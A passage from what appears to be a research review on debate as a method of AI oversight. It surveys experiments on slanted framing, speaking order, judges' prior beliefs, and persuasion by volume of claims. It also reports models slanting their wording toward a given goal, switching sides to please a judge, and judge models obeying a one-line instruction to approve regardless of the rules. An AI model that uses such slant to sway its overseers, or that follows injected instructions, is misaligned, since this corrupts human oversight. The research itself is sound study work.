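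In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending correct answers, and judges were more accurate when copies of those debaters argued with each other. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness lowered judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues saw the same contrast between debate and consultancy when they compared GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, although people and GPT-4 differ in more than persuasiveness.

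The pattern was weaker in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Every debater did better when defending the truth. That advantage grew slightly with the debater's skill in tasks with an article hidden from the judge, but showed no clear trend in tasks without one. Picking the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy.

There are also reasons to doubt that the tournament measured rhetorical skill. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, so much of their persuasiveness may have come from better factual content. The researchers also imposed strict word limits, because they had found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when the arguments were worse. The limits were sensible, but they removed one way for a debater to become more persuasive without being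 more truthful.

The dishonest side may have been artificially weak as well. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, and debaters with the wrong answer often conceded until the researchers revised the prompts. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also puts far less pressure on a debater than training it on thousands of verdicts would. The upward trend comes from model judges, since people judged only the most persuasive debaters in the main trial.

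The case for more persuasive debaters is strongest when a quotation can settle the question, because a more skilled honest debater will find the right one more often. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an "alternative narrative" that the judge cannot disprove. Verified evidence prevents such invention, but in the dispute over the deleted files, both sides can quote every fact accurately. Debaters would use any further skill to select and describe those facts, and these experiments do not show which side would gain more from it.

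## Experiments that slant one side before human judges

Measuring the effect of framing requires two versions of the same debate that differ only in how one side argues. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published AI-written mystery debates that provide such pairs. Much larger experiments have measured how far AI systems can move people's opinions when nobody argues back. Those experiments give a better idea of which techniques persuade people most.

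### Sixty-eight debates about four mysteries

The four stories concern a missing football player and the thefts of a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most. In the necklace story, the honest debater accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the bedroom carpet. The other debater accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

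Each side has three turns: an opening that selects favourable facts, an argument for its accusation, and a rebuttal. Debaters may interpret the facts differently but may not invent facts or bring in outside evidence.

Liu and colleagues slanted one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways and left the other side's turns unchanged.

| Technique | What the slanted side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
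|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made one interpretation the starting point and returned to it in the rebuttal | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Added a second supporting reason, with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

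As an example of jargon, the instructions to the model described a witness's mistake about timing as "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure".

Liu and colleagues wrote 68 debates, with one unslanted debate and 16 slanted ones for each story. They applied each technique to each side in turn and wrote two versions each time. Because the honest side was slanted as often as its rival, they could measure the effect of slant separately from the effect of being right.

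Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without seeing the original story. They had to open the turns in order and could go back to earlier ones. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the side accusing the real culprit.

### The size of the shift

Liu and colleagues called the first speaker Side A and the second Side B. They then fitted a logistic model:

log-odds of choosing Side A = α + βX

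X is 1 when Side A is slanted, −1 when Side B is slanted and 0 when neither is. A positive β means that slant moves verdicts towards the side that uses it. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. Under the model, participants would therefore choose Side A 69.3 per cent of the time when Side A is slanted and 52.0 per cent of the time when Side B is. The average shift is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

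None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own, and there was no evidence that their effects differed. Only about 75 people judged each one, too few to detect a shift of this size reliably. The evidence supports an effect of slant in general, but does not show that jargon or any other single technique works.

The model also assumes that slant helps both speakers equally on the log-odds scale, but in the raw figures only the second speaker seemed to gain from it. Participants chose the first speaker 71 per cent of the time when neither speaker was slanted, 67 per cent when the first speaker was and 50 per cent when the second speaker was. However, only 72 people judged unslanted debates, so the 71 per cent could be off by about 10 points. The 17-point gap between slanting the first speaker and slanting the second is better established than how much either speaker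 gains over an unslanted debate.

Slant did not change average accuracy, because it helped the honest side about as often as it hurt it. Participants were right between 51 and 52 per cent of the time in both slanted and unslanted debates.

Those accuracy figures also show that the debates did little to help people find the culprit. The estimated β almost equals the 0.35 in the toy model of slant, and these were close cases, where slant matters most. The participants could not check the story or see verified quotations, and Liu and colleagues had chosen a plausible rival for each culprit. The shift would probably be smaller in debates like those of Khan and colleagues, where a quotation could often settle the question.

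### Who speaks first

Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the unslanted debates, at 75 per cent versus 32 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, which would mean that order had more influence than any slant they tested.

However, they never changed the order within a story. The honest side always spoke first in the football and necklace stories, and always second in the briefcase and trophy stories. The gap could therefore mean that the second pair of debates was harder.

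Two details count against that explanation. Votes on the mystery website suggest that each pair contained one story whose culprit was obvious to readers and one whose culprit was harder to identify. Six AI models that judged the unslanted debates were also right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. But the website's readers saw the full stories, and AI models may have order preferences of their own. The facts Liu and colleagues selected for the debates could still have made the culprit harder for people to identify in the second pair. Running every debate in both orders would settle the question.

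### What participants noticed

After giving a verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing. In slanted debates, 55 per cent said yes, compared with 49 per cent in debates with no slant, which suggests that many were guessing or reacting to ordinary advocacy. Of those who judged a slanted debate, only 30 per cent correctly named the slanted side, and 11 per cent identified the technique.

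The people who correctly identified the slanted side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. They may have noticed the slant and discounted it. But they were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even if recognition reduced the influence of slant, it did not make people more accurate. Those who named the slanted side were right 52 per cent of the time, and the others were right 51 per cent of the time. This makes sense because discounting a slanted speech helps only when the speaker is wrong. A judge who automatically marks down jargon or exaggeration will also reject some honest debaters.

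Experience and confidence did not clearly protect participants either. People who said they were familiar with the technique used in their debate followed the slanted side as often as people who were not. More confident participants were no more accurate and were slightly more likely to have chosen the slanted side.

Liu and colleagues also read the reasons that 242 participants gave for their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent of the others. This might suggest that judges should concentrate on physical evidence, but the result comes mostly from the necklace story:

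| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Relied on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond necklace | 29 of 34 right | 4 of 16 right |
| Missing football player | 12 of 19 right | 31 of 41 right |

In the other two stories combined, only three people relied on physical evidence. In the necklace story, the heel marks pointed to the real culprit, so anyone who found them convincing was likely to be right. In the football story, people who relied on physical evidence did somewhat worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also didn't seem to protect people from slant. In the slanted debates, participants who relied on it sided with the slanted debater 69 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for everyone who gave a reason.

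One participant's explanation shows how hard it can be for a judge to recognise slant. This person chose the side accusing the colonel and called its argument more persuasive because it drew attention to the large pockets. Liu and colleagues had lengthened that side's case, but the participant did not mention its length.

### What the experiment leaves open

Before showing the slanted debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if the slant moved at least one model's verdict towards the slanted side and moved none away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from slant that had already worked on at least one model, and a typical first attempt would probably achieve less. The result is still relevant to AI oversight despite this selection, because training also selects for what works.

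A bigger limitation is that the opponent never responded to the slant. Its speeches came from the unslanted debate, and its rebuttal addressed a fixed summary of the accusation instead of the slanted debater's actual words. If a debater used jargon to make a weak point sound stronger, for example, the opponent never translated it into plain English. Hearing an opposing case did not remove the effect of slant, but the experiment did not test what would happen if the opponent objected to the slant directly.

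Liu and colleagues also never slanted both sides of the same debate. Two debaters trained against each other might both use these techniques and largely cancel each other out, as the two sides did in Pennington and Hastie's mock trial. The gain to a single slanted side may therefore overstate the harm.

Some of the techniques changed more than framing. The length condition added a reason and new supporting facts from the story, and it had the largest estimated effect. The effects of the other three averaged about 7.8 points. The fallacies included the straw man, a misstatement of the opponent's argument that a judge can check by rereading the debate. Jargon comes closest to a test of wording alone, but the interval for its effect runs from almost 4 points opposite to the expected direction to nearly 18 points in the expected direction.

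The experiment also used only four stories. The analysis treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although many participants judged the same story and some judged the same debate. The interval therefore reflects variation among participants more than variation among stories. The effect might be quite different in a dispute about computer code or a scientific result.

Liu and colleagues gave the models detailed instructions about which technique to use and what each sentence should do, and did not test whether debaters would discover these techniques through training.

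### Persuasion when nobody argues back

In most research on AI persuasion, a person talks to one AI system that is trying to change their mind, with no opponent arguing the other side, much as in a consultancy. Most of these experiments concern political questions with no agreed answer, but they are large enough to compare persuasive techniques much more precisely than Liu and colleagues could.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Each model received one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories,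 appeal to the listener's moral values, or provide facts and evidence.

The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences.

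Personalisation increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on personal details such as age, gender and party affiliation.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness much better. It accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models that AI companies had prepared for public use. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These figures are only correlations, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign the number of claims each model made. A model that makes more claims may also differ in other ways, such as giving better explanations.

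### Limiting an AI system to human speed

A second set of experiments comes closer to testing the effect of volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had about eight hours of paid research time, but the AI models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

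The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. The AI system still had a 4.1-point advantage. That advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

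The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment does not show which was responsible. Two other findings suggest that it was the number of claims. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell further than their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Emphatic language did not explain the AI models' advantage, since they used fewer intensifying words than people did.

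But more facts do not always make an AI system more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a US experiment with 12,988 people that used the same instruction to provide facts and evidence. Overall, this instruction was no more effective than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

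Newer models may also make many more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports 2.0 claims per message from a chatbot tested in 2026, about 2.9 times the rate in the 2025 experiments, even though the persuasion prompt was the same. The newer model is the most likely reason, but the comparison was not controlled.

### What happened to accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, AI models used as fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, and their ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

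They also had a separate model, trained on earlier conversations, choose the reply likely to be most persuasive from at least 12 options at each turn. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the combinations of model, instruction and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

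The false claims themselves may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors seem to have been a by-product of including more material.

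Still, listeners did little to discourage errors. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned something.

### From conversations to debates

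Political conversations and debates require different amounts of attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 US voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For some voters, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36.

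One reason for the smaller effect is that the persuasive assistant never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of the people who had it. A debate judge's job is to read the arguments, so the larger effect from the open conversation is more relevant to debate.

The same researchers also ran a test closer to slanted description. People discussed social media with the assistant, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the effect of talking to an AI system fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Such fading would not help a debate judge, who gives the verdict straight after reading the debate.

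The weak results for storytelling and moral appeals do not show that wording has little effect on judges, because no one held the facts constant in those comparisons. A model that told more stories could also have made fewer claims. The outcomes also differ, since Liu and colleagues counted choices between two suspects, while most of the political experiments measured changes in agreement on a scale. The larger studies do suggest that a debater trained to persuade may gain more from adding claims than from polishing its language. The length condition in the detective debates, which added a reason with its own facts, fits that pattern, though its effect was not clearly larger than the others.

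An opponent could help a great deal by pointing out false claims, which people rarely spot by themselves. A long list of true claims is harder to answer. If a debater makes 37 claims for a wrong answer, an opponent with the same amount of space cannot discuss them all and still present its own case. If the claims are all accurate, the opponent also has to explain why they should count for less than a few facts on the other side.

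## Experiments that reword the case before model judges

Model judges will probably give most of the verdicts in training, and they are easier to study than people. An experimenter can give one model the same facts many times, change only the wording, and count how often the decision changes. Models changed up to a third of their decisions in one experiment and about 3 per cent in another. Much of this difference depends on whether a written rule decided the case.

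### Rewriting the description of a case

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, assembled 24,070 decisions between two options, covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal obligations. An AI model then rewrote them after being told to keep the facts the same. Some rewrites stressed a particular value, so that a social media post "with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". Others gave one option immediate consequences and the other distant ones, or described one option more vividly. Each rewrite favoured the option that the judging model had rejected when it read the original.

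The researchers also tested plain paraphrases, which changed the words without favouring either option. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the figure for plain paraphrases in brackets.

| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses a value | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Shifts the time horizon | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
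| Adds vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

A plain paraphrase changed 11 to 23 per cent of decisions, so these small models were unsteady to begin with. Stressing a value changed decisions more often than a paraphrase did, by 15 to 26 percentage points. Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Some rewrites may also have changed the facts. A reader who learns only of a "contested idea" no longer knows that anyone considers the post harmful. The time-horizon rewrites may have had a similar problem in triage, where the task is to decide who needs treatment most urgently. Informing the judge that one patient's outcome will come "right now" nearly tells it the answer. These rewrites had their largest effect in triage, where they changed 55 to 79 per cent of decisions.

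Models other than the main three were also sensitive to rewording. Stressing a value changed 30.5 per cent of GPT-4o mini's decisions and 40.6 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, changed 86 per cent of its decisions across all three kinds of rewrite. In more than half of those changes, the probability it gave each option moved by less than 15 percentage points, so it must have been nearly undecided before the rewrite.

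### Trying to remove the effect

When Hwang and colleagues told the judges to be objective, the share of decisions that the three main models changed when the framing changed rose from 22–32 per cent to 51–53 per cent. Asking the models to reason before deciding also raised the share. But two random answers to a two-way question differ half the time, so these prompts may have made the models more erratic rather than more responsive to the framing.

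The researchers had more success with a method called VALIGN, which alters the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. VALIGN first adds an instruction to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to rely on core values. It then changes the hidden state at one layer of the model:

h′ = (h + αw) − Σ<sub>i</sub> [(h + αw) · v<sub>i</sub>] v<sub>i</sub>

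Here w is a direction that the researchers extracted while the model described the values behind its decisions, and α sets how strongly to push the state along w. The four v<sub>i</sub> are the directions in which the state moved most when the researchers changed a case's time horizon or vividness. The subtraction removes the part of the state that lies along those four directions.

VALIGN lowered the share of changed decisions from 28.6 to 13.2 per cent for Llama, from 21.9 to 18.2 for Mistral and from 32.3 to 21.1 for Qwen. Fewer changed decisions do not imply greater accuracy, since a judge that always chose the first option would never change its decision. On the personal-obligation cases, accuracy rose for Qwen and fell for Llama under all three kinds of rewrite. Mistral's accuracy on value-stressing rewrites fell by 18.8 points, to 42.1 per cent. Triage accuracy improved slightly, but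 only to between 46 and 54 per cent, which is close to chance.

### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

The rewritten cases had no opposing speaker, but in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had two AI agents argue for different answers before a judge, with one turn each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. One agent explained the correct answer in neutral terms, and the other argued for a false answer with emotion and complete confidence. A judge built on the same model chose between them. Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Granite, Phi and Qwen families.

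Agarwal and Khanna wanted to count confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. For each verdict, they multiplied the judge's stated confidence, on a scale up to 1, by the higher of the two probabilities it gave the answers. With c<sub>i</sub> as the result for verdict i, their measure is

confidence-weighted override rate = (sum of c<sub>i</sub> over wrong verdicts) / (sum of c<sub>i</sub> over all verdicts)

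Suppose a judge gets two verdicts out of ten wrong. If its confidence is 0.8 when wrong and 0.4 when right, the weighted rate is 33 per cent. If those confidence levels are reversed, the rate is 11 per cent. The measure captures only relative confidence, so the judge scores 20 per cent whether its confidence is always 0.9 or always 0.3.

All five models sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most made this mistake least often when answers ran to about 90 to 120 words, and Phi-4 stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong. But the false answer was always written forcefully and the true one plainly, and a judge that already held the misconception might have made the same mistake if both answers had been plain. To tell whether the style or the misconception caused the errors, an experimenter would have to swap the styles, as Liu and colleagues did when they slanted each side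 of their mystery debates in turn.

### Emotional pleas when a rule decides the case

Chun and Elkins found almost the opposite. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B, on nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. Some versions of the case added the applicant's moving account of housing insecurity, and others added a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden.

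The pleas changed approval rates by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.4. The models responded correctly in 82 per cent of checks in which the researchers changed a relevant fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, so they were not just repeating one answer.

Chun and Elkins put the effect of the pleas at 0.003 on the Cohen's h scale, about a hundredth of 0.3, the low end of their range for people. In a case that would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.003 would move approvals from 50 per cent to 50.15. The interval extends to about 0.035, so the data firmly support only a gap of at least eightfold. The comparison is also indirect, because the human figures come from earlier research on other tasks, many of which had no rule that fixed the answer. A human loan officer with a strict credit-score cut-off of 680 might also turn down an applicant who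 had a score of 672 and pleaded hardship.

When the researchers removed the clauses that barred personal stories and placed the plea among the case facts, the shift was still only 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.8. However, the models still had the credit threshold and the other criteria for a decision. In an additional, less clear-cut case, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the plea moved approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 17.9. That is too uncertain to establish an effect, but a dispute over "substantial progress" is more like a dispute over "reasonable care" than a credit check is.

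Although the models resisted pleas, seven of the eight obeyed a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules, which raised approvals by 51 points. Other researchers have shown that people can fool automated graders with text written for that purpose.

### A sympathetic defendant

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes. The legal issue was whether a conviction required proof that the aid was specifically directed at those crimes. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The versions also differed in whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction.

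The human judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, though with so few judges the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 61. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions, and it upheld the conviction about 22 points less often when the earlier ruling pointed the other way. Law students in a separate experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Tests on other models largely confirmed the result.

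This experiment is closer to a debate than the loan cases, because GPT-4o read briefs from both the prosecution and the defence. But the sympathetic details concerned the defendant's character and had little bearing on the legal question, so a judge could set them aside without interpreting the disputed conduct. The 100 decisions also came from repeated runs of one model on one appeal, so they measure that model's consistency more than the reliability of model judges in general.

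GPT-4o's reliance on the earlier ruling also depended on the prompt. Posner and Saran later told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should do the same. Sympathy still had no significant effect, but the earlier ruling stopped influencing its decisions. A developer who adds an instruction about one kind of slant would need to check that the judge still weighs everything else properly.

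### Jurors who hear from the defendant

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested newer models on much less clear-cut cases. Wu used GPT-5.4 to create 500 disputed criminal cases and 12 juror profiles with different political views. Twenty models played the jurors and gave verdicts with and without an emotional statement from the defendant, for a total of 432,000 decisions.

Between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. When verdicts changed, the statement often did not help. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict became harsher. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict in 13.7 per cent of comparisons and a milder one in 7.9 per cent, whereas Gemini 3 Flash gave a milder verdict in 15.0 per cent and a harsher one in 5.3 per cent. GPT-5.5's verdicts moved in each direction about 9 per cent of the time. Random variation between runs could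 explain GPT-5.5's even split, but not why other models' verdicts changed more often in one direction.

Some of the simulated jurors read remorse as an admission of guilt, while others treated a highly emotional speech as a reason to look harder at the evidence. The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics predicted changes more consistently than the emotion or remorse in the statement did. Asking a model judge to adopt a persona may therefore introduce another bias.

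The statements in Wu's experiment could include a new defence, such as fear of retaliation, and a juror who ignored a credible defence would be making a mistake. An unchanged verdict is therefore not always a sign of good judgement. The experiment shows how often new testimony changed a verdict, not how often new wording did.

### Why the results differ

Apart from the rule-bound cases, the simulated jurors and the models that read rewritten cases changed their decisions at similar rates. Wu's simulated jurors changed 14 to 32 per cent of their verdicts, and the three main models in *Framing Matters* changed 22 to 32 per cent of their decisions. The results can seem further apart than they are because "most verdicts stayed the same" and "a quarter of decisions flipped" can describe nearly the same result.

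| Experiment | Did a rule decide the case? | Where did the slant appear? | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Often not | In the description of the case or its options | 22–32% |
| Wu | No, the facts were in dispute | In the defendant's own statement | 14–32% |
| Chun and Elkins | Yes, usually a threshold | In the applicant's own statement | 3% |

Subject matter does not explain the gap, because both sets of cases include triage. The rule-bound triage cases gave numerical criteria, such as an oxygen level below 92 per cent, and emotional pleas had almost no effect on the decisions. In the rewritten triage cases, the models had to weigh one patient against another, and changing the time horizon often reversed the decision. The two sets also used different kinds of slant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. But a numerical criterion gives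 the judge something to check that does not depend on how the patient is described.

The speaker may also matter. A judge can discount a statement it knows comes from the applicant, but it has less reason to discount the description of the case, since it has no other account to compare it with. A debate judge is between these two situations, because it knows both speakers are advocates but may learn most of the facts from them.

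Differences between models matter less than they first seem to, because a model that resists one kind of slant may still be swayed by another. Hwang and colleagues and Chun and Elkins both tested a Mistral 7B model. It changed more than a fifth of its decisions on the rewritten cases, but emotional pleas lowered its approvals by only 2.6 points on the rule-bound ones. GPT-4o mini was the steadiest of Wu's 20 jurors, yet it changed 30.5 per cent of its decisions when a rewrite stressed a different value.

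Of these three experiments, only Wu's used the most recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment that tested rewording most closely used small or older models, so its figures may not apply to more capable ones.

The dispute over the deleted files, where the agent's instructions did not mention the folder, is closer to the cases in which rewording changed many decisions.

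### Judges that reward agreement

A judge's verdict can also stay the same because it was fixed before the judge read the arguments. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. The collection of 27,756 arguments let the researchers compare similar arguments for opposite conclusions. In one example, a model gave 1 to the bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and 6 to the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can". People gave both a 1, because neither offers any evidence.

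Across models, agreement alone raised a bare assertion's average score by up to 3.4 points. Telling the models to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement did not remove the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. In 88 per cent of the explanations that researchers read for overrated bare assertions, the model acknowledged the lack of evidence and then justified a high score anyway. A judge can therefore mention a weakness in an argument when explaining its verdict, even if that weakness had no effect on the verdict.

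To test whether the models were simply rewarding truth, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained copies of one model on documents that either praised or criticised him. After the favourable training, the rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. These shifts were unusually large, and the average was closer to one point. Since there was no truth about Anvik for the model to recognise, the ratings must have followed the training.

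The same bias appeared when seven models judged debates in which both speeches had the same structure. On harmful claims, the models gave the speaker defending the true side a higher score, with gaps ranging from 0.36 points for OLMo-3 7B to 2.22 points for Gemma 2 9B. Asking OLMo-3 to explain its reasoning increased its gap to 2.86 points.

This bias would make a debate judge more accurate whenever the judge's existing belief is right. But if that belief is wrong, the honest debater starts at a disadvantage that better arguments may not overcome. A debater also gains by presenting its answer as something the judge already accepts.

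### Debaters' beliefs and the last word

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied the debaters' beliefs instead of the judge's. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently. They started with 300 questions about morality and opinion and dropped any that at least one of four models answered differently when the question was paraphrased. This left only 145 questions, another sign that wording matters when no rule or fact settles the answer. The four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

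All four debaters won more often when they defended positions that matched their beliefs. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated the ones that went against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and found that they tended to cite more evidence.

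So the arguments that won debates were not the ones that rated best on their own. This could be because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to agree with the debaters' original answers, so a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's. The judge chose the same position in about 85 per cent of repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs had a large influence. The contrast is tentative because different models judged the debates and rated the arguments.

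The experiment also bears on the original proposal to let debaters choose their answers. The researchers described a judge whose personality conflicted with a model's belief, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, and switched much less often when they were given no description of the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that free choice would let a debater abandon a bad answer, but it also lets a debater abandon an answer it believes if the judge looks hard to convince.

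Speaking order had a strong effect. When the debaters took turns, the second could answer everything the first had just said and also had the last word. The second speaker won significantly more often than chance in every pairing of models except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pairing produced 290 such debates, so the second speaker would win about 145 by chance and would be unlikely to win more than about 162.

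In Liu and colleagues' mystery debates, most human participants instead chose the first speaker. The questions and formats differed, so this does not establish a general difference between people and models, but developers cannot assume that a speaking order that is fair with one kind of judge is fair with the other. Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both sides wrote each round at the same time, and the judge read the arguments in both orders. This is not possible when the sides take turns, because each reply depends on the statement before it.

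### How models slant facts when they have a goal

In most of these experiments, the writers of the slanted accounts were told to slant them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests whether a model will do so when given only an ordinary goal. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gives three facts in favour and three against. A model writes one neutral summary and another as an employee of an organisation that wants the person to say yes. The instructions for the second summary state the goal but do not tell the model to mislead.

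The researchers compared the two summaries on coverage, order and wording. The coverage score measures whether the goal made the model include more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, and omitting one extra unfavourable fact would raise it by a third. The order score is the increase in how often a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one. For wording, an AI evaluator scored each mention of a fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. Calling a cost "just $8,900", for instance, would count as favouring the goal. The table shows four of the 12 model configurations.

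| Model | Coverage | Order | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.004 | 0.035 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.085 | 0.234 |
| DeepSeek V4 with extended reasoning | 0.002 | 0.171 | 0.305 |

The models rarely left out unfavourable facts. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest coverage score, omitted only roughly one extra unfavourable fact in every 11 summaries. The models slanted their wording much more often. A wording score of 0.196 means that giving a model a goal tilted a net one in five mentions in favour of that goal. Extended reasoning did not reliably reduce slanted wording. It raised DeepSeek V4's wording score from 0.174 to 0.305 and Qwen3 32B's only from 0.179 to 0.209.

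Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether the slanted summaries changed readers' decisions. Their models also had only six short facts to summarize, which fit easily into a summary. A model working from a long document would have to leave out much more and could choose what to omit. In these summaries, omission was one of the smallest distortions, and the larger ones were in order and wording. An opponent in a debate can easily correct an omission.

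## What debaters learn when trained to win

A model with an ordinary goal already slants its wording towards that goal. Training adds a reward for each verdict won, so any slant that sways the judge should become more common. In recent training runs, models have learned to persuade without being right, both alone and in debates. But in debates, the answers have sometimes improved even as the arguments got worse.

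### Approval without correctness

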